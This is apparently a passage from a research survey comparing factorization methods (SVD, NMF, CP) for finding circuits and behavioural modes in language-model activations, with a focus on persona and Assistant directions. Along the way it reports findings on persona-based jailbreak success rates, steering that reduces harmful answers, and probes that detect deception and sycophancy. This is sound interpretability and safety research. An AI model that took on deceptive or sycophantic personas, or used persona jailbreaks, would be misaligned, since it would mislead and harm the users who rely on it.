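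For each task, they took 100 examples and wrote five paraphrases of each. They calculated how a small change in each weight would affect performance on the task, and averaged these gradients over the five paraphrases. For the attention weights and the MLP weights at each layer, they put the averages in a separate matrix with one row per example and one column per weight. They kept enough of each matrix's top singular vectors to account for 95% of the sum of its squared entries. Averaging should reduce the effects of wording, while the top singular vectors capture what the examples have in common.

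A head's score depends on how much of these singular vectors falls on its weights, and on how consistently the gradients for the whole block point in one direction. In GPT-2 Small, the ten highest-ranked heads for the John and Mary task were all in a 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Across tasks, the rankings were about as good as those from standard attribution methods, which need matched pairs of normal and altered prompts. Ranking heads by the size or consistency of their gradients alone was clearly worse.

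SVD's main weakness, finding the right space but the wrong directions within it, doesn't matter here. Let U_h contain the entries of the singular vectors that belong to head h. Rotating the vectors by R doesn't change the total size of these entries:

‖U_h R‖² = ‖U_h‖²

The score therefore depends only on the space, so the method doesn't have to find the correct rotation. Gradients also have meaningful signs, which SVD can handle directly. But the method finds which heads matter for a task the researcher has already chosen. Dividing those heads into smaller groups would bring back the rotation problem.

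### Factorizing attributions

Instead of recording how strongly each feature fires, a researcher could record how much it affects the output:

attribution = activation × gradient of the output with respect to that activation

A feature that fires without affecting the output would then have an entry close to zero. Components would group features that affect the output on the same prompts, which is closer to what a circuit requires. There seem to be no published nonnegative factorizations of this kind.

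The main difficulty is that attributions can be negative. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, a negative gradient means that the feature inhibits the output. Here are invented attributions to the correct answer for two features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Prompt 3 | −2 | 1 |

SVD needs only one component, with prompt loadings proportional to (1, 2, −1) and feature loadings proportional to (2, −1). The sign reversal in prompt 3 is plausible because a feature for Texas might promote the right answer when that answer is "Austin" and suppress it when it is "Sacramento".

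Plain NMF can't represent the negative entries. There are several ways around this, each with a cost:

- **Semi-NMF** allows negative feature loadings but not negative prompt loadings. One component can describe the first two prompts, including the opposite effects of the two features. Prompt 3 needs another component because its signs are reversed. With more than one component, it also needs an added constraint to be unique.
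- **Splitting** gives each feature one column for its positive attributions and another for its negative ones. Plain NMF then works, and the additional zeros may help to make the answer unique. But NMF doesn't know that the two columns belong to the same feature. It also needs two components here, so one pattern and its reversal look like separate groups.
- **Dropping the signs** leaves one component, with prompt loadings (1, 2, 1) and feature loadings (2, 1). This hides the reversal and treats the two features as allies. If two features have attributions of 3 and −3, ablating them together may have no net effect, even though the group appears important.

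Arora and colleagues set negative similarities to zero, which avoids mixing features with opposite effects but puts an inhibitor in a different group from the features it opposes. That may be the right choice for steering, but a complete circuit would include both the inhibitor and those features.

A third axis might help. For example, an array could record each feature's effect on several possible answers in each prompt. A CP decomposition can still be unique even with negative loadings, but a best-fitting one may not exist.

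Positive and negative attributions can cancel when summed over a prompt. If a feature has attributions of 2 on one token and −2 on another, their sum is zero. An array with one row per prompt should therefore keep positive and negative totals separate.

Attributions can also miss important features. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, ablating only one may change nothing. Both might then have attributions near zero, even though ablating them together would remove the answer. Gradient-based estimates can also be inaccurate for large changes. Guo and colleagues found that when they steered features at five times their maximum activation, the estimate was wrong by more than half for most features. Attribution is useful for proposing groups, but testing them still requires interventions.

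### An experiment to compare the methods

The country and translation tasks would be a good place to start, because researchers already know that some groups of features can steer them. If the prompts have matching positions, CP can use a three-way array of prompts, positions and features stacked across layers. NMF, SVD and SVD with varimax rotation can use the same data as a matrix with one row for each position in each prompt, and clustering can use the correlations between the matrix's columns. A second round could replace activations with attributions, using the options above to handle negative values.

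Every method should produce the same number of groups, with the same number of features in each. For example, the researcher could keep the 20 features with the largest loadings in each component. An SVD component can have both positive and negative loadings, so the features on each side should count as a separate group.

The next step is to match groups to concepts without choosing them by hand. The researcher could ablate each group on one set of prompts and assign each concept the group whose ablation most reduces its correct answers relative to other answers. The main test would be whether these matches hold on prompts with new wording. Testing new countries would be harder because a group for China can't be expected to help with Peru, but relation groups should work for countries that weren't in the original prompts.

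Ablation could set each feature to its average activation instead of zero, which is less likely to push the model into an unusual state. It should also leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so that the only change comes from the chosen features. Several controls are necessary:

- random groups with the same number of features at each layer
- random groups whose removal changes the activation vectors by a similar amount
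- the features with the largest individual attributions, without any grouping

Almost any large disruption can make the correct answer less likely, so a fall alone doesn't show that a group is a circuit. In three of their four domains, Birardi and Paulo found that intervening on random features suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the supernodes did, but rarely produced the intended replacement. The experiment should therefore also measure accuracy on unrelated questions, the share of valid answers, and whether amplifying another group produces the expected answer.

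Two standard scores would show how much of the behaviour a group explains. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define them using a measure m of performance, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one:

faithfulness = (m with only the group intact − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated)

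completeness = (m with the group ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3 with only the group intact, and 2 with only the group ablated. Then faithfulness is 0.75 and completeness is 0.5. The group can produce most of the behaviour by itself, but the other features can produce half of it without the group. For a question with several steps, these scores make more sense for a union of groups, since a single group may cover only one step.

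A researcher could test whether a group is a circuit by ablating only its early features and rerunning the model. If it is, the group's later features should change more than equally active features outside the group. The rerun matters because, as Li found, an attribution graph can miss features that switch on.

The pattern of results across methods would be more informative than which method did best. If rotated SVD matched NMF and both beat ordinary SVD, the problem with SVD would be its choice of directions rather than its use of signed values. If CP beat NMF on new prompts, the third axis would be useful. If simple clustering did as well as either, there would be little reason to use a factorization for these tasks. If attributions gave much better groups than activations with every method, the choice of data would matter more than the choice of algorithm.

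The experiment would require a manageable amount of compute. Testing eight methods and controls with 50 groups each on 200 prompts takes 80,000 runs of a small model, less than twice the number of interventions in Birardi and Paulo's study. Repeating the experiment with another SAE would take about as many runs again and would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the choice of SAE.

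## Whether factorization finds behavioural modes

Most interventions on circuits target a single answer, such as the name of a capital city. A behavioural mode such as refusing lasts for a whole response and can appear on any subject, so showing that a method has found one requires different evidence. PCA has already produced a strong result on behavioural modes, which counts against the idea that SVD fails where nonnegative factorization succeeds.

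### What would count

A component is a good candidate for a behavioural mode if it meets four conditions:

- It stays active through most of a response.
- It accompanies the same behaviour across many topics.
- Its loading predicts the behaviour on prompts that played no part in the fit.
- Strengthening or removing it changes the behaviour and little else.

A component for cooking may last for a whole response, but it disappears when the model behaves the same way in a conversation about law. The modes planted in user embeddings were kinds of shopper, so recovering them doesn't test whether factorization can separate behaviour from topic.

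The choice of tokens in the record also matters. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, using a direction that separates its default Assistant character from other personas. Steering the model only while it was writing hardly changed its activations on the user's tokens. They suggest that the model uses this direction to represent the user during the user's turn. But the persona carries over between turns. Editing what the attention blocks had stored at the model's own earlier tokens changed its answer to "who are you?" from a "ghost in the machine" to a "language model" in all ten trials. A record for finding behavioural modes should therefore probably pool over only the model's responses.

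### The Assistant Axis

The direction in those experiments comes from *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They began with 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost. For each role, they used five prompts telling the model to play it and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses. A language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, to get role vectors. They subtracted the overall mean from these vectors and applied PCA.

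| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

The largest component was similar in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The default Assistant was near one end of this component but closer to the middle of the others. Later components were harder to interpret and differed more between models.

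For most interventions, Lu and colleagues used a closely related direction, which they call the Assistant Axis ("axis" here does not mean an axis of an array). They computed it by subtracting the average role vector for full role-play from the default Assistant's average activation. In the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the largest principal component was above 0.71, and the two worked about equally well in interventions.

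Steering away from the Assistant made the models more willing to become a character. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and steering towards the Assistant reduced the harmful answers.

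The researchers also tried a gentler intervention, which changes an activation vector x only if its projection onto the direction v falls below a threshold τ:

x ← x + max(τ − x · v, 0) v

At the best settings for Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks.

The direction's value in one response also correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the next question, at 0.39 to 0.52. However, the direction doesn't show which character has replaced the Assistant. Demons gave more harmful answers than angels, even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

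The evidence on persistence is mixed. The models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and drifted away in therapy-like ones. But their position depended more on the user's latest message than on where they had been, so some of the persistence may come from users staying on one subject.

This is the strongest case against the claim that SVD fails. PCA found an interpretable direction that recurs across questions and models, and changing it changes behaviour. However, the design of the experiment helped a great deal, because every role answered the same questions and averaging removed much of the variation in topic before PCA began. On 18,777 responses from real chats, the persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance, and Lu and colleagues think the rest reflects content and syntax. If SVD were applied directly to ordinary chats, its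 largest components might well reflect topics. The list of roles also affects which component is largest, and the researchers recommend their contrast direction for other models because the largest component may not always separate out the Assistant.

The direction also changes with language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages on Qwen 3 32B. Cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.97. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89, so sampling noise was greater there, but too small to explain the gap. With a threshold set in English, the gentler intervention would have altered the model's default state in all 30 other languages. If SAE features differ between languages in the same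 way, CP may need several components to represent one Assistant, because each component fixes the proportions of its features.

### Probes in persona coordinates

A probe trained to detect deception in one dataset often fails on another because it has learned quirks of the first. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested whether persona components could help. For deception, they made role vectors for eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. For sycophancy, they used five flattering characters and five critical ones. In both cases, the largest principal component separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones.

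Mahadik and Skapars then described each response by its position on the top three components and trained a probe on those three numbers. With Llama 3.2 3B and ten datasets, this improved detection for most pairs of different training and test datasets, but sometimes worsened it within a single dataset. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and the gains were largest when a probe trained on one cluster was tested on the other. After comparing against random subspaces and PCA on the datasets themselves, they concluded that persona vectors are a useful guide to harmful behaviour across contexts.

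This is good evidence that PCA can find a useful space, but weaker evidence about the individual components. Rotating the three coordinates would not change this kind of probe's predictions, because its penalty depends only on the total size of the weights. Using one component as a classifier, with no further training, is a better test of the directions. The largest component worked fairly well in this test, but the smaller ones were less reliable on most datasets. Both tests also depended on people choosing which characters counted as deceptive or sycophantic.

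One direction may not be enough for every persona. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, trained a classifier to detect a persona, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. In Llama 3 8B, scaling all the removed directions together could significantly suppress five of six personas and significantly amplify three of those five. A PCA baseline was much less consistent, and its effect was reversed for writing in capitals, perhaps only because the sign of a PCA component is arbitrary. The baselines also added a fixed vector, while the new method rescaled the persona signal already present, so the extra directions may not account for all of the improvement.

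### What SAE features show

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied personas through individual SAE features. They compared the default Assistant, role-play and storytelling settings in Gemma 3 4B. The role-play personas were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a talking dog. Most of the 42,500 prompts involved a user expressing an emotion, and each response was 50 tokens long.

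The SAEs had about 65,000 features at each of three layers. The researchers looked only at the tokens between turns, "you" in the user's message and "I" in the response. They kept a feature if it

- fired in at least 40% of samples at a token between turns, or 60% for pronouns,
- did not fire about equally often for the Assistant, every persona and the stories,
- still fired when they reworded the role-play or story instruction (a test they applied only to the tokens between turns), and
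- had a consistent effect on the output when they steered with it.

They counted a feature as shared if its average activation for every speaker was at least half of its highest average for any speaker.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features before filtering | 11,755 | 31,357 | 26,364 |
| Features kept | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Shared by all four personas | 34 | 30 | 12 |
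| Shared by the personas and the Assistant | 24 | 20 | 9 |

The personas therefore keep some of the Assistant's features and add their own. One shared feature makes the model validate the user's emotions, and it fired in at least 99.5% of samples for each of the five speakers. Features specific to one persona, such as those for teaching or animals, became more common in later layers.

Danilov and colleagues also report that story characters lack this Assistant core, but their filter partly guarantees that result by removing features that fired about equally often in all six categories. Under the filter's entropy formula, a feature equally common among the five speakers would survive only if it fired less than about a sixth as often in stories. Steering gives independent support, since most features that added Assistant-like traits to the role-play personas did not do so for story characters.

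Two layer 9 features come closest to a behavioural mode, which the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. One fired in 4% of default Assistant samples, 45% of samples for the teacher, at least 97% for each of the other personas, and all stories. In role-play and stories, it stayed on for long stretches of character speech. Suppressing it made the model sound like an Assistant describing a character instead of speaking as that character. It also fired in 23% of default responses to users who expressed stress, and some of those responses became oddly theatrical. The other feature acts more like a switch, firing on only 1% to 3% of tokens. Averaging over the response would nearly erase this brief signal, but maximum pooling would preserve it.

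As a control, the researchers steered with 150 random directions, and none brought out the Assistant. But they identified the features using known settings and then labelled their effects with the help of a language model. They did not factorize the record, so the study does not test NMF, though NMF results could be checked against its findings.

### One signed direction or two components

The Assistant Axis puts the Assistant and role-play at opposite ends, but Danilov and colleagues found Assistant features active during role-play. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

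| | Assistant core | Immersion | Core minus immersion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Role-play | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Like "A minus B" in the small SVD example, the signed direction gives role-play the same value as a text with neither behaviour. Two nonnegative components distinguish these cases.

A signed direction is the better description when more of one behaviour always means less of the other. If core and immersion always added up to one, a single number would describe both, where NMF would need two components. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, make this argument about individual features. Their SAE keeps the largest activations regardless of sign, and one of its features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". The SAE did better than two nonnegative designs on probing and steering tasks in four language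 models. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that a nonnegative SAE needs two opposite features for a dense variable but only one for a variable that is usually zero.

Refusal seems to suit nonnegative components better. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cone of up to five dimensions in which every nonnegative combination of directions strengthens refusal. The absence of refusal also need not be a separate behaviour.

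A researcher could decide between the two descriptions by plotting one component's loadings against the other's. If the contexts lie along a line from one component to the other, a signed direction is the simpler description. If many contexts have both components or neither, two components are more informative. Two behaviours that exclude each other may still be better described by two components. Poetry and computer code, for example, rarely appear together, but most texts contain neither.

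Whether factorization finds behavioural modes may also depend on whether the record holds activations or effects. Danilov and colleagues found that suppressing 11 of 92 features linked to vivid storytelling made the model act more like the Assistant. Features that push the output in opposite directions can still be active in the same response, so a nonnegative description may suit their activations, while a signed one may suit their effects.

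### Separating a persona from the Assistant core

Nobody appears to have applied NMF to these persona features, so what follows is an inference from the uniqueness theory. Plain NMF can't cleanly separate a component that occurs only where another one does, and a persona that always brings the Assistant core with it is exactly this case. Suppose the record is

| | Core feature | Immersion feature | Dog feature |
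| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog persona | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Story | 0 | 1 | 0 |

NMF can separate core from immersion here, because the default answer has only the core and the story has only immersion. But the dog feature fires only when both are present. The third component could contain just the dog feature, with the core and immersion components also active in the dog persona. Or it could contain all three features, with the other two components inactive in that persona. Both factorizations fit perfectly, as do all the mixtures between them.

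This ambiguity affects the main question about personas. One version suggests that the dog persona builds on the Assistant, and the other suggests that it replaces the Assistant with a separate character that happens to share some features. A minimum-volume rule would pick one, but the choice would come from the rule, not the data.

More varied contexts could resolve the ambiguity. If the data also included a story about a dog, with activations (0, 1, 1), and a default answer about dogs, with activations (1, 0, 1), the dog feature would occur once without the core and once without immersion, and the exact three-component factorization would become unique. Danilov and colleagues deliberately used different characters for stories and role-play, so their record may lack some of these combinations. Features that fire only when the model plays a persona would remain ambiguous even with the extra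 contexts.

A layer axis might help with those, as it did in the code example, if the core and the persona-specific features have different layer profiles. In Gemma, the number of features that bring out the Assistant fell from eight to two between layers 9 and 22, while the number for particular concepts rose from two to 42. But these counts come from a separate SAE at each layer, so they are only weak evidence of the profiles that matched features would have.
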